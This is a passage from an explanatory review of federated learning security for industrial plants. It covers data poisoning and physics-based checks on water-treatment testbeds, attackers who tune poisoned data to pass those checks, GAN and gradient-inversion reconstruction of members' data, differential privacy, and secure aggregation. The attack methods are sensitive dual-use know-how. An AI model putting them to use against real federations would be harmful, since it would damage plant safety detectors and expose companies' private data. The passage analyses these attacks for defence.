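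The study's design probably exaggerates the worst results. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues divided the readings at random, so an attack reading in the training set could come from almost the same moment as one in the test set. The recurrent autoencoder's contaminated training data could even include readings from its own test set. A detector would be more likely to catch an attack that only resembled its contaminated training data. On the other hand, all the detectors had alarm thresholds set on clean, labelled data, which a plant with poorly kept records may not have.

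### Two rules that water has to obey

In a federation, an update computed from false readings may look like any other. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposed letting a member contribute to a round only if its readings satisfy the plant's process invariants, which are physical relations that hold whenever the plant runs normally. Engineers already used such relations to raise alarms in running plants.

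The first relation is conservation of mass. In a tank with constant cross-section $A$, the level $L$ changes with the difference between inflow and outflow:

$$A \frac{dL}{dt} = \sum_{\text{in}} Q - \sum_{\text{out}} Q .$$

Over a short interval $\Delta t$, here 5 seconds, the flows hardly change, so the change in level is a weighted sum of the flow readings $F_j$ plus a constant:

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_j a_j F_j + c .$$

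The weights $a_j$ are close to $+\Delta t/A$ for an inflow and $-\Delta t/A$ for an outflow, and $c$ absorbs leaks and sensor bias. The second relation links a pump or valve to a flow meter. When the pump runs steadily, the meter should show its usual flow $\bar{f}$, and when the pump is off, the meter should show zero. The amounts by which a row of readings departs from the two relations are

$$r_{\text{tank}} = \Delta L - \Big(\sum_j a_j F_j + c\Big), \qquad r_{\text{pump}} = F - s\,\bar{f},$$

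where $s$ is 1 if the pump is on and 0 if it is off. The check skips the pump rule while a pump is switching.

A program extracts the rules from a clean recording, so nobody has to derive them from the plant's drawings. For the pump rules, it looks for flows that form two tight clusters, one for each state of a pump. For the tank rules, it fits the change in level to all the flow readings with a penalty that removes unhelpful ones, and keeps the equation if it explains at least 60% of the variance. It then measures the departures on another clean stretch of data and sets each rule's tolerance at

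$$\varepsilon = 1.5 \times Q_{0.999}(|r|),$$

one and a half times the value that 99.9% of the departures stay below. A row is bad if it exceeds the tolerance of any rule that applies to it. The coordinator admits a batch if at most 1% of its rows are bad.

### One row worked by hand

Nijsse and colleagues do not print the fitted weights, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that a tank has a cross-section of 2.5 m², 1 litre per second flows in and 0.5 flows out. In 5 seconds the tank gains 2.5 litres, or 0.0025 m³, and its level should rise by

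$$\frac{0.0025\ \text{m}^3}{2.5\ \text{m}^2} = 0.001\ \text{m} = 1\ \text{mm}.$$

Suppose the rule predicts a rise of 1 mm per row, and 99.9% of the departures from it on clean data were below 2 mm. The tolerance is then 3 mm. If a sensor reports a rise of 1.4 mm, the departure is 0.4 mm and the row passes. In one of the recorded SWaT attacks, an intruder lowered a level reading by 1 mm every second while the tank was filling. With rows five seconds apart, the reading changes by $-5$ mm per row. The departure is $-5 - 1 = -6$ mm, which is outside the tolerance, so the row is bad. A batch of 1,000 rows is rejected if more than ten rows are bad.

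The tank rule in this example limits the error in each row but not the total error over time. An intruder who falsifies the change in level by slightly less than 3 mm in every row would shift the reading by about 2 metres in an hour (720 rows), and none of the rows would count as bad. A frozen reading would also pass, because a change of 0 mm is only 1 mm away from the expected rise.

### Ten members cut from one recording

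Nijsse and colleagues tested the check on three water systems. SWaT has six treatment stages and 51 sensors and actuators. WADI, another physical testbed, distributes water to consumers and has 127 channels. BATADAL is a simulation of a city's distribution network, with seven tanks and hourly readings for a year. They also used a fourth testbed, HAI, which simulates part of a power station, to find out where the method stops working.

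On SWaT, the federation had ten members, three of them malicious. BATADAL had five members, two of them malicious. All the members shared an autoencoder that reconstructed ten rows at a time. The malicious members spliced false data into 25% of their rows and repeated these until they made up half of each batch. They produced the false data in four ways:

- Replay inserts recorded attacks and presents them as normal operation.
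- Channel roll shifts the pump and valve states by five minutes relative to the other readings.
- Permutation shuffles those states among moments when the plant was running in a similar way.
- Optimised perturbation shifts sensor readings by up to 2.5 standard deviations, in the directions that do most harm to a stand-in detector.

Channel roll leaves every channel's average and spread unchanged, so testing one channel at a time would not detect it. But it produces data in which pumps are off while water flows through them. The physics check rejected every such batch on SWaT. It rejected none of the 25 honest members' datasets from the three systems, and the worst of these had 0.51% bad rows.

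However, the rules were unusually easy for the honest members to satisfy, because they came from an earlier part of the same plant's recording. The ten SWaT members are consecutive pieces of that recording, each about six and a half hours long. *On the Tradeoffs of On-Device Generative Models in Federated Predictive Maintenance Systems* (2026) also splits the SWaT recording in time order, into five members.

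Real plants have different tanks and pumps, so each would need its own rules, mined from its own clean recording. Someone would have to vouch for that recording, because a malicious plant could supply a noisy one to get wide tolerances. The experiment does not test this, since the coordinator's rules are correct from the start. It also does not show how often the check would reject an honest plant that changes its equipment or starts operating in a way not covered by the clean recording.

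The experiment also cannot measure the harm from wrongly rejecting honest members, because the shared detector had the same F1, 0.771, with seven honest members as with ten. In a federation of different plants, a wrong rejection might remove the only examples of some kind of equipment.

Later recordings from the same testbed would provide a modest test of how long the rules remain valid. Nijsse and colleagues used the SWaT release of December 2015, and SUTD's *Summary of available datasets* lists others up to March 2026. Even within the 2015 release, the chemical sensors' readings drifted by up to 18 times their normal spread between the normal days and the attack days, so Nijsse and colleagues had to leave those sensors out.

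### Targeted recall and overall F1

The attackers wanted the detector to miss a few chosen attacks. Nijsse and colleagues therefore measured targeted recall, the share of rows in those attacks that raise an alarm. With plain FedAvg, the four kinds of false data lowered targeted recall by 6.0 to 8.6 percentage points, while overall F1 did not fall.

F1 barely reflected the attackers' effect in 20 replay runs. Targeted recall averaged 19.8% when only the seven honest members trained and 13.3% when the attackers joined them, while F1 went from 0.771 to 0.773. The chosen attacks are too short to affect F1, because more than 88% of the test rows are normal and one ten-hour attack accounts for roughly two thirds of the rest.

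Even without attackers, though, the detector raised an alarm on only about a fifth of the targeted rows. The poisoning worsened a detector that was already weak on those rows. An operator may need only a few alarms to notice an attack, so the detector did not necessarily miss four attacks in five.

The next table compares seven aggregation rules. The second and third columns cover the four kinds of false data, with three runs for each. The last column gives the share of the damage that the physics check removed in the 20 replay runs.

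| Rule | Poisoned updates admitted | Targeted recall lost (points) | Replay damage removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 100% | 6.0–8.6 | 82% |
| Median | 100% | 4.2–6.2 | 68% |
| Norm clipping | 100% | 2.7–6.5 | 92% |
| Trimmed mean | 34% | 1.4–5.3 | 77% |
| FLTrust | 8–11% | 1.4–2.0 | 63% |
| FoolsGold | 73–100% | up to 6.0 | no reliable effect |
| Krum | 0% | 9.2 | no poison to remove |

Krum accepted no poisoned updates but still lost 9.2 points, more than FedAvg. Nijsse and colleagues attribute the loss to Krum passing on only one member's update, since that member's data may prepare the detector badly for the chosen attacks. The loss was the same for all four kinds of false data, which fits this explanation. Krum lost a point or more in only three of the 20 replay runs, so the 9.2-point loss may largely reflect bad luck in a few runs.

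The check and the aggregation rules address different attacks. Members that train on honest data and then alter the update pass the check every time. Under FedAvg, reversing the sign of the update caused a loss of 7.1 points, and enlarging it caused a loss of 8.8.

FLTrust did well against both kinds of attack, losing at most 2.0 points in any of these tests. In the replay runs where poisoning did measurable harm, FLTrust without the physics check lost 2.2 points on average, about as much as FedAvg lost with the check. But FLTrust's reference data were a clean 5% of the same plant's recording, an advantage that a coordinator of ten different plants would not have.

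### An attacker who obeys the rules

The figures for damage removed already assume an attacker who knows the rules and tolerances. This attacker takes the poisoned batch $\tilde{X}$ and looks for the smallest correction that makes it acceptable:

$$\min_X \lVert X - \tilde{X} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |r_j(x_t)| \le 0.95\,\varepsilon_j$$

for every row $x_t$ and every rule $j$ that applies to it. The attacker leaves the pump and valve states alone and adjusts only the sensor readings, in up to 30 passes, stopping once fewer than 0.5% of the rows are bad.

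On SWaT, the check admitted 3 of 60 replay batches before this correction and 38 of 60 after it, so it then excluded only about one of the three attackers per run. Most of the protection came from the correction, which distorted the poisoned data so much that the detector learned less from them about the real attack. One corrected batch had a flow meter reading of $-62$ m³ per hour. A simple limit on each sensor's range would have caught that batch, although an attacker could easily add the same limit to the correction.

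Nijsse and colleagues calculate the damage removed as

$$1 - \frac{R_{\text{honest}} - R_{\text{checked}}}{R_{\text{honest}} - R_{\text{unchecked}}},$$

where each $R$ is a targeted recall. Under FedAvg, the three averages were 19.8%, 18.6% and 13.3%, which gives $1 - 1.2/6.5$, or 82%. Pooled over five aggregation rules, apparently all except Krum and FoolsGold, the result was 78%, with a 95% interval from 57% to 97%. The correction alone accounted for 55%, and excluding batches added the rest.

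These percentages leave out every run in which the attack did less than one point of damage, including nine of the 20 runs under FedAvg, so they measure how much the check helps when poisoning works. The check removed all the damage when it excluded all three attackers, and between 19% and 40% when it excluded none.

Results from the other two systems provide little support. On BATADAL, the check rejected all six replay batches before the correction and admitted all six after it. On WADI, replay never lowered the detector's targeted recall by a full point, so there was little damage to remove.

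A more capable attacker would search all the batches that satisfy the rules for the most harmful one, rather than make the smallest correction, and would also shape the resulting update to pass the aggregation rule. Nijsse and colleagues do not address this case, so 78% is an estimate for one particular attacker, not a guaranteed level of protection.

### Attacks that break no rule

The rules can expose an attack only if the plant measures the quantities involved. The first five SWaT rules covered 12 of the 35 recorded attacks, meaning that more than 1% of the rows in each attack broke a rule. They missed the ten-hour attack completely. Nijsse and colleagues then loosened the mining criteria, accepting tank equations that explained only 40% of the variance, and obtained nine rules. These covered 20 attacks, including the ten-hour one, in which 89% of the rows broke a single tank rule.

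The larger set was therefore a response to an attack in the test data, and operators of a plant that had never suffered that attack would not have known to loosen the criteria. The choice mattered because, with five rules, excluding batches added no statistically significant protection beyond the effect of the correction.

That leaves 15 attacks that an attacker could replay without correction. The experiment redrew its target attacks for each run, but an attacker who knows the rules would choose from these 15. WADI offers an attacker even more choice. It has no meters for consumer demand, so the program found no reliable tank rules, and the seven pump rules covered only 3 of 14 attacks.

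Genuine data in the wrong order also pass the check. Nijsse and colleagues cut normal recordings into twelve segments and rearranged them. Every row inside a segment obeys the rules, so violations can appear only where segments join, and on average at most 0.36% of the rows broke the rules. On the HAI dataset, which includes a boiler and steam turbine, the program found no pump rules and only three weak balances, and the check accepted all the data, including fabricated data.

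An attacker could also get past the check by including rows from the ten-hour attack, as long as they made up no more than about 1.1% of the batch, since $0.89 \times 1.1\%$ is just under 1%. In the tests by Ozbek and colleagues, a 1% dose halved the F1 of the recurrent autoencoder. The F1 of the ordinary autoencoder in this federation would probably fall much less, particularly with seven honest members, but Nijsse and colleagues tested only far larger doses.

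A stricter threshold is not an easy remedy because the useful range is narrow, even for members that all come from the same plant. The check rejected one honest member at a threshold of 0.5% and admitted nearly every corrected batch at 2%.

### Proving that hidden data obey the rules

The coordinator cannot run the check itself without seeing the readings, and it cannot trust members to report the result honestly. Nijsse and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Their proof concerns the training data, whereas earlier work used these proofs for properties of the update, such as its length.

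1. The member takes a batch of 1,024 rows and computes a 32-byte code from it. The member cannot change any row afterwards without changing the code, and the code does not reveal the rows.
2. Once all the members have sent their codes, the coordinator publishes a random number, which determines 32 rows to check.
3. The member computes a proof that these 32 rows belong to the batch it committed to and that at most one of them is bad.
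4. The coordinator verifies the proof and excludes the member for the round if the proof fails.

Computing the proof took 12 seconds and 3.8 gigabytes of memory on a laptop-class processor. Verifying it took 0.29 seconds. The proof is 806 bytes long, so it adds almost nothing to the traffic.

The weakness is the small sample. If a share $p$ of the rows is bad and the 32 draws are roughly independent, the chance of finding at least two bad rows, and so rejecting the batch, is

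$$1 - (1-p)^{32} - 32\,p\,(1-p)^{31}.$$

| Share of bad rows | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 5% | 48% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 20% | 99% |

Crude attacks almost always fail. Nijsse and colleagues found that a replay batch with 23% bad rows failed 99.8% of the time, while honest batches passed 98.5% of the time. But a batch with five times the permitted share of bad rows would pass in about half of the rounds, so the proof is much more lenient than the 1% threshold suggests. The results for how much damage was removed come from the full check, not the sampled one.

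Checking more rows would help but take longer. Going from 16 rows to 32 raised the time from 6.55 to 12 seconds. At that rate, checking all 1,024 would take about six minutes, and it would also need far more memory. That might be acceptable for a federation that trains once a week.

The main problem is that nothing connects the batch to the update, and a larger sample would not fix this. A malicious member can commit to honest readings, prove that they obey the rules, and then train on poisoned ones, so the coordinator receives a valid proof with a poisoned update. Nijsse and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest two remedies. The member could prove that it computed the update from the committed batch, but proofs of neural-network training still require far too much computation. Alternatively, the coordinator could demand the data from occasional rounds and repeat the training, but this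 would reveal some of the readings that the proof was supposed to hide.

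## Reconstructing another member's data from the shared model

A member or the coordinator of a federation can also use the training to learn what another member's data contain, because the updates and the shared model both depend on those data.

### Why an update contains data

In the simplest case, anyone who sees an update can calculate the data exactly. Suppose the first layer of a network computes $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij} x_j + b_i$ from the readings $x_j$, and $L$ is the error on a single record. By the chain rule,

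$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\, x_j , \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_j = \frac{\partial L / \partial W_{ij}}{\partial L / \partial b_i}.$$

If a record has a scaled temperature of 0.8 and a scaled pressure of 0.3, and the gradient for the bias $b_i$ is 0.5, then the gradients for the two weights are 0.40 and 0.15. Dividing the weight gradients by 0.5 gives back 0.8 and 0.3.

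This method fails when the gradients are averaged over several records. Suppose the batch also contains a record with readings of 0.2 and 0.9, for which the gradient for $b_i$ is $-0.3$. The average gradients are then 0.1 for $b_i$, and 0.17 and $-0.06$ for the weights. Dividing the weight averages by 0.1 gives 1.7 and $-0.6$, which match neither record. Real updates usually combine many records and many training steps, so an attacker needs better methods.

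A manufacturer's potential losses depend on the data. Lee, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance*, considered chip companies that jointly train a model to trace circuits in electron-microscope images. A recovered image would show part of a proprietary chip layout, which a competitor or counterfeiter could use.

*Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel, 2026) considers equipment makers that coordinate their customers' joint training of a model to diagnose faults. Leaks could reveal that a customer runs its machines in a sensitive operating regime or has unusually many failures. The equipment maker often sells the customer a long-term service agreement, so it could use this information when negotiating the next one.

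### Sharing only part of each update

In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2015), Shokri and Shmatikov tried to limit leaks by having members share less. In their scheme, a member downloads the shared parameters, trains for one pass through its own data and calculates how much each parameter has changed. It then uploads only some of the changes, such as the largest 10% or 1%, and the server adds them to the shared parameters. The member can also add random noise to the changes before uploading them.

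They tested the scheme with 30 to 150 members, each with 600 pictures of handwritten digits. A member training alone reached an accuracy of 93.2%, and a model trained on pooled data reached 99.2%. Joint training was better than training alone even when members shared only 1% of their changes, and when the members took turns it came close to the pooled result. (The paper's introduction credits members who share 10% with an accuracy of 99.14%, but in the results that figure belongs to a single learner who updates only 10% of the parameters at each step.)

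Shokri and Shmatikov assumed that members might be curious but would follow the protocol. Two years later, *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) described an attack on their scheme by a member that only appeared to follow the protocol.

### A generator trained against the shared model

Like PoiCGAN, the attack uses a generative adversarial network, but its purpose is to reconstruct pictures rather than to cause errors. Suppose the victim has pictures of classes $a$ and $b$, and the attacker wants to know what class $a$ looks like. The attacker has pictures of $b$ and also declares a class $c$, for which it has no real pictures.

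1. The members train normally until the shared model is reasonably accurate.
2. The attacker downloads the model and uses a copy as the discriminator. Its generator produces images and adjusts its parameters so that the copy classifies them as $a$ with more confidence.
3. The attacker labels the generated images $c$, trains on them along with its own data, and uploads the result.
4. The victim trains on its real pictures of $a$ and uploads its own changes. The attacker then downloads the improved model and returns to step 2.

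In effect, the generator $G$ is trained to lower $-\log p_w(a \mid G(z))$, where $p_w(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the shared model with parameters $w$ assigns to class $a$ for image $x$. The shared model acts as the discriminator and learns class $a$ from the victim's real examples, so the attacker never needs a real picture of $a$.

The false labels in step 3 make the victim's later updates more informative. Suppose $a$ is a flange with six bolt holes and the generator has produced only plain discs so far. Once the attacker has trained the shared model to classify plain discs as $c$, the model will tend to mislabel the victim's real flanges too. The victim's software corrects this error by making the model respond more strongly to the holes, which the generator can then learn to draw.

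Hitaj and colleagues compared the attack with a passive version that left out the false labels. The false labels made the images of digits clearly sharper, even after 50 passes per member. They also sped up the joint training, so a coordinator that watched only the model's accuracy would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

### Digits, faces and the one-member class

In the digit tests, the victim had images of 0 to 4 and the attacker had images of 5 to 9, plus an eleventh class for its generated images. Hitaj and colleagues show reconstructed digits both when members exchanged all parameters and when they exchanged only 10%. The generator started to work well once the shared model's accuracy reached about 80%.

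Another experiment used 400 photographs of 40 people, ten of each. When the people were divided between two members, the attacker obtained good likenesses, although some were noisy. In a larger test, each of 40 honest members had photographs of one person, and the attacker had no data. The attacker trained only on images from its own generator but still reconstructed a victim's face. The evidence for all these results is side-by-side pictures, with no numerical measure of how closely they match.

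The attack works best when only one member has data for the targeted class, as was true of every targeted class in these tests. The generator learns what is typical of a class rather than copying particular pictures. If a class contains only one person's face, a typical picture shows what that person looks like. But when six steelworks all have pictures of scratches, the generator produces a typical scratch, which reveals little about any one of them.

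In industry, the condition could hold for an unreleased product, a proprietary part or a fault that has occurred at only one plant. A coded class name would not protect it. When Hitaj and colleagues ran a generator on a class of about 6,000 horse pictures, it produced images of animals that were probably recognisable as horses, whatever the class was called.

"Deep Models Under the GAN" concluded that joint training is worse for privacy than giving all the data to one company, because any member can attack any other. This seems too strong for most industrial data. A company that holds the pooled data sees every record, whereas this attack produces typical examples of a class, which are sensitive only for some classes.

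Hitaj and colleagues also expected the attack to work against Google's federated learning, even with secure aggregation, because the attacker needs only the shared model. That is plausible, but they tested only the 2015 scheme. With ten members, FedAvg's averaging would dilute both the attacker's false labels and the victim's response to them.

### Gradient inversion

An attacker who sees a single member's update can try to reconstruct the actual records behind it. *Gradient inversion* starts from a random input and label, calculates the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until that gradient matches the real one. If the victim's gradient is $g$, the attacker looks for

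$$\min_{x',\, y'} \; \big\lVert \nabla_w L\big(f_w(x'), y'\big) - g \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $f_w$ is the shared model and $(x', y')$ is the invented record. The attacker can do this on its own computer, without sending anything to the victim. Later versions use a generative model to favour realistic images, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) also lists attacks that recover large batches or combine the leaks from many rounds.

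Gradient inversion is mainly a threat from the coordinator, which normally receives each member's update separately. An eavesdropper on an unencrypted connection could also use it. An ordinary member usually sees only the combined model, so in a federation with more than two members, an attacking member would have to disentangle everyone's records at once.

*Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (Phong, Aono and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that Shokri and Shmatikov's scheme could leak data to a curious server. It proposed encrypting the gradients so that the server can add them without reading them. This protects members from the server but not from another member that trains a generator against the shared model.

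The early demonstrations probably exaggerated the danger for ordinary images. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) studies image classification and object detection with a coordinator that follows the protocol but tries to learn about members' data from their updates. It judges reconstruction improbable for modern networks with training settings chosen for performance, even when a batch contains only one image. Three of the five researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which makes federated learning software, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

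### Chip images and load curves

Chip images may be more exposed. Lee and colleagues report that they recovered electron-microscope images from updates, although the images' high resolution and the network's complexity made the attack harder. They had to estimate the gradients from changes in the model's weights, and assumed that the attacker had limited access to the correct outlines of the circuits.

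This is consistent with Valadi and colleagues' findings because the chip model performs segmentation. It assigns every pixel to a part of the circuit, so its output is much more detailed than that of a network for classification or object detection. Together, the two studies suggest that a company should test the attack on its own type of model before relying on either result.

Sensor data need a different version of the attack. *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that forecast time series such as electricity demand. A factory's electricity demand could show when its furnaces run or how many shifts it works. The attack uses a separately trained model to estimate a range for each hidden value from the gradients. It then searches for a series that matches the gradients, stays close to those ranges and has a plausible trend and daily or weekly pattern.

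Across four forecasting models and four datasets, their method reduced the average percentage difference between the real and reconstructed values by a factor of at least 2 to 10 compared with earlier attacks. If the earlier reconstructions were very poor, even a tenfold improvement may leave a poor one, so the factor alone does not show how much a factory would reveal. The result does show that the failure of attacks designed for images is weak evidence that sensor data are safe.

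### Hiding the model, or limiting downloads

The generator attack needs a copy of the shared model, so one defence is to withhold it. *Secure collaborative deep learning against GAN attacks in the internet of things* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol in which members never receive the model's parameters. They train it by exchanging messages, with separate procedures for the different layers of a convolutional network, the usual type for images. The protocol is meant to prevent both the server and the members from seeing anyone else's data. Chen and colleagues report good accuracy and efficiency on two real datasets.

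According to a later paper by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the protocol relies on a trusted third party. Competing manufacturers would have to agree on one, and it would become an obvious target. A plant that receives the finished model's parameters can still attack then, although it can no longer influence the victim's training. A plant that never receives them has to rely on an outside service for every prediction its inspection line needs.

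In *A Robust Adversary Detection-Deactivation Method for Metaverse-oriented Collaborative Deep Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) limit how often members can download the model. Each member gets a credential for a fixed number of downloads, and the server temporarily blocks a member that asks too frequently. The server also checks uploaded changes on a small part of the network, and a "firewall" layer blocks them from reaching the rest until they pass. Human reviewers can then permanently exclude a suspicious member.

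The download limit works only if attackers need to download the model more often than honest members do. The 2017 attacker took its turn, downloaded only the agreed number of parameters and trained its generator on its own computer. A limit strict enough to stop this attack would also stop honest members from training.

Checking uploads for changes that make the model perform worse is better suited to detecting poisoning than reconstruction. In the generator attack, the shared digit model still exceeded 97% accuracy despite the false labels.

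Li and colleagues tested their network on radar images of ten types of military target, such as tanks and trucks. The small part of the network was 83.6% accurate and processed 127 images per second, compared with 91.8% and 47 per second for a larger version. This shows that the check is fast, but not that it catches attackers. The only evidence on the generator attack is one comparison of a successful reconstruction with a failed one, and the caption and the text contradict each other about which is which. The tests did not include a malicious server.

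### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one part of the data from the output of a calculation. A randomised method $\mathcal{M}$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P[\mathcal{M}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[\mathcal{M}(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means strong privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. With $\varepsilon = 1$, replacing one unit can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) cites guidance from the US standards institute NIST under which values of $\varepsilon$ up to 1 count as strong privacy.

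The protection that differential privacy gives depends on whether it covers one record or all of a member's data. Record-level noise hides whether a plant's data include a particular picture, but not what the plant's pictures have in common, which is what the generator learns. If $\delta$ is zero, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for one record weakens to $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ records together.

Hernandez and colleagues want their fault-diagnosis method to prevent leaks about high failure rates, but its privacy guarantee covers only individual records. If one plant has 10 failures in 1,000 records and another has 60, their datasets differ in at least 50 records. A guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ for each record then allows the probability of a given output to differ between the plants by a factor of $e^{50}$, which is no protection in practice. In most of the settings tested, on simulated industrial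 faults and public datasets, their linear classifier outperformed other methods with privacy noise, especially when the noise was strong.

Hitaj and colleagues tested their attack with the record-level noise from the 2015 scheme. The generator still worked with privacy budgets of 10 and 100 per parameter. With a budget of 0.01 the generator failed, but the shared model also learned nothing.

These budgets apply to each parameter, and the digit network has about 105,000 parameters, so a budget of 0.01 adds up to an $\varepsilon$ of about 1,000 per pass through the data. The experiment therefore shows that the 2015 noise was ineffective, but it did not test a model that learns well with a much smaller $\varepsilon$, such as 5. Hitaj and colleagues argue that the attack would work against such a model too, because record-level noise does not hide a whole class.

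### The cost of hiding a whole member

Noise that hides all of a member's data would protect against the generator attack, as Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge, though they did not know how to build a practical system with it. In a federation of a few companies, the arithmetic is discouraging. If the coordinator clips each of $K$ updates to length $S$ and averages them, replacing one member's data can move the average by up to $2S/K$. A standard formula for the noise on each parameter in one round, valid for $\varepsilon$ up to about 1, is

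$$\sigma = \frac{2S}{K\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)} .$$

With ten members, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this gives $\sigma = 0.97\,S$. Over the 105,000 parameters of the digit network, the noise vector would be more than 300 times as long as the longest possible average update. With 1,000 devices in a round, it would be about three times as long, and choosing those devices at random from a much larger number would reduce the noise needed. Member-level noise is therefore far more practical when a hundred thousand pumps train the network than when ten steelworks do.

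Record-level noise reduces accuracy less because one record among 10,000 has little influence on a plant's update, but it still reduces it. *Private Computation Space* (2026) reports on a model trained across ten agricultural stations in different climate zones. Without noise, the model explained 88% of the variance in the quantity it predicted. With central noise, it explained 84% at $\varepsilon = 10.49$, which allows a factor of about 36,000 in the definition above. In a separate task, where the members fine-tuned an existing model and each added its own noise, the shared model did worse than one trained at a single site, which removes the reason for joining. But central noise protects a member only if that member trusts whoever adds the noise.

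Training also takes longer, because the software has to clip the gradient of every record separately. In a test on hospital data, *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) measured an increase from 486 to 2,012 seconds.

A company with one especially sensitive class can more simply leave that class out of the joint training and add it to its own copy of the model afterwards. If no other member has pictures of the part, the company loses little, since it would have had to supply all the examples anyway.

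## Finding poisoned updates that are encrypted or masked

Members can encrypt or mask their updates so that the coordinator cannot reconstruct their data. But most defences against poisoning need the coordinator to inspect each update separately, so hiding the updates can make poisoning easier.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

Suppose plants A, B and C have updates of 4, 6 and 5, and want the coordinator to learn only their sum. Each pair of plants agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 999, called a mask. A and B choose 700, A and C choose 520, and B and C choose 310. One plant in each pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Results wrap around at 1,000, as the hours on a clock do at 12.

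| Plant | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +700, +520 | 224 |
| B | 6 | −700, +310 | 616 |
| C | 5 | −520, −310 | 175 |

The coordinator adds 224, 616 and 175 and gets 1,015, which wraps around to 15. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so only the sum of the updates remains. The coordinator can't learn anything about A's update from 224 alone, because any update could have produced it with suitable masks, and all masks are equally likely.

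This method is called secure aggregation. If member $i$ has update $x_i$ and shares the mask $m_{ij}$ with member $j$, it sends

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j>i} m_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} m_{ji} \pmod q ,$$

where $q$ is the number at which the results wrap around. Members do this for every parameter, after rounding it to a whole number. They also need a way to remove the masks of a member that loses its connection halfway through, since those would otherwise stay in the sum.

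Now suppose plant B sends a poisoned update of 600 instead of 6. With its masks, this becomes 210, which looks no stranger than 616. The coordinator gets a sum of 609 and a mean of 203. It may suspect that something is wrong but cannot tell which plant is responsible. If it could see 4, 600 and 5 separately, it could take the median and get 5. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and does not stop adversarial updates.

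In principle, the coordinator could compute a median or run Krum on encrypted updates, but in practice this is slow because these rules require many comparisons. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, explain that comparing even two hidden numbers takes a fair amount of computation, because the steps of the calculation must not reveal anything about them.

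### DP2Guard splits each update between two servers

*DP2Guard* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method with less overhead for the industrial Internet of Things (networks of connected factory devices). It replaces the single coordinator with two servers. Each member splits its update $g$ into two parts, $g^{(1)}$ and $g^{(2)}$, draws a random mask $r$, and sends $g^{(1)} + r$ to server 1 and $g^{(2)} - r$ to server 2. The two messages add up to $g$, but neither is meant to reveal it alone. Members do not have to agree on masks.

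The two servers must not collude, because together they can read every update. Han and colleagues also assume that both servers follow the protocol and that at most half of the members are malicious.

With the same three plants, server 1 might receive 300, −150 and 75, and server 2 might receive −296, 156 and −70. The servers then look for poisoned updates as follows.

1. Each server subtracts its own average from its numbers. Server 1 gets 225, −225 and 0, and server 2 gets −226, 226 and 0.
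2. Server 1 sends its results to server 2, which adds the two lists and gets −1, +1 and 0. These are the differences between each plant's update and the average update. In a real network, each difference $\hat g_i$ is a long list of numbers.
3. Server 2 gives every member two scores. The spectral score is $s_i = (\hat g_i \cdot v)^2$, where $v$ is the direction in which the updates vary most. The other score is the median of the cosines between $\hat g_i$ and the other members' differences.
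4. It sorts the members into two groups by these scores. If the groups are far enough apart, it treats the smaller one as malicious. Otherwise, it treats everyone as honest.
5. It adjusts each member's trust score and uses the scores as weights in the average.

The test in step 4 is meant to avoid excluding honest members when nobody attacks. It treats the groups as separate if the distance between their centres is at least $\alpha$ times the average distance of members from their own group's centre. The method only requires $\alpha > 1$, which seems too low. If there are many members, all honest, and one score dominates and is normally distributed, the ratio of these two distances is about 3.3, so any smaller $\alpha$ would exclude honest members.

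For the trust score, server 2 measures the distance $d_i$ between a member's two scores and the centre of the honest group, and calculates

$$T_i^{\text{new}} = \beta\, T_i^{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{1+d_i}, \qquad \beta = 0.7 .$$

The memory is meant to stop members that alternate between honest and malicious behaviour. But a member with a perfect record keeps a trust score of at least 0.7 after its first attack. The description of the method excludes such a member from the average, but the printed formula includes every member. In a federation of ten, software that followed the formula would give the attacker about 7% of the weight, with no limit on the length of its update.

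### Digits, clothes and photographs

Although DP2Guard is meant for industry, Han and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. There were 50 members, 10% to 40% of them malicious, and training lasted 300 rounds. In the label-flipping attack, malicious members changed 30% of their labels. In the other three attacks, they altered their updates using knowledge of all the honest ones. The Fang attack pushes in the opposite direction to the average honest update. Min-Max moves as far from that average as it can without being unusually far from other updates, and Min-Sum does much the same but uses the sum of the squared distances.

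The table shows percentage accuracy on the photographs, with uneven data and 40% of members malicious. Multi-Krum averages the several updates that score best under Krum, and DnC filters members by a spectral score.

| Rule | Label flipping | Fang | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
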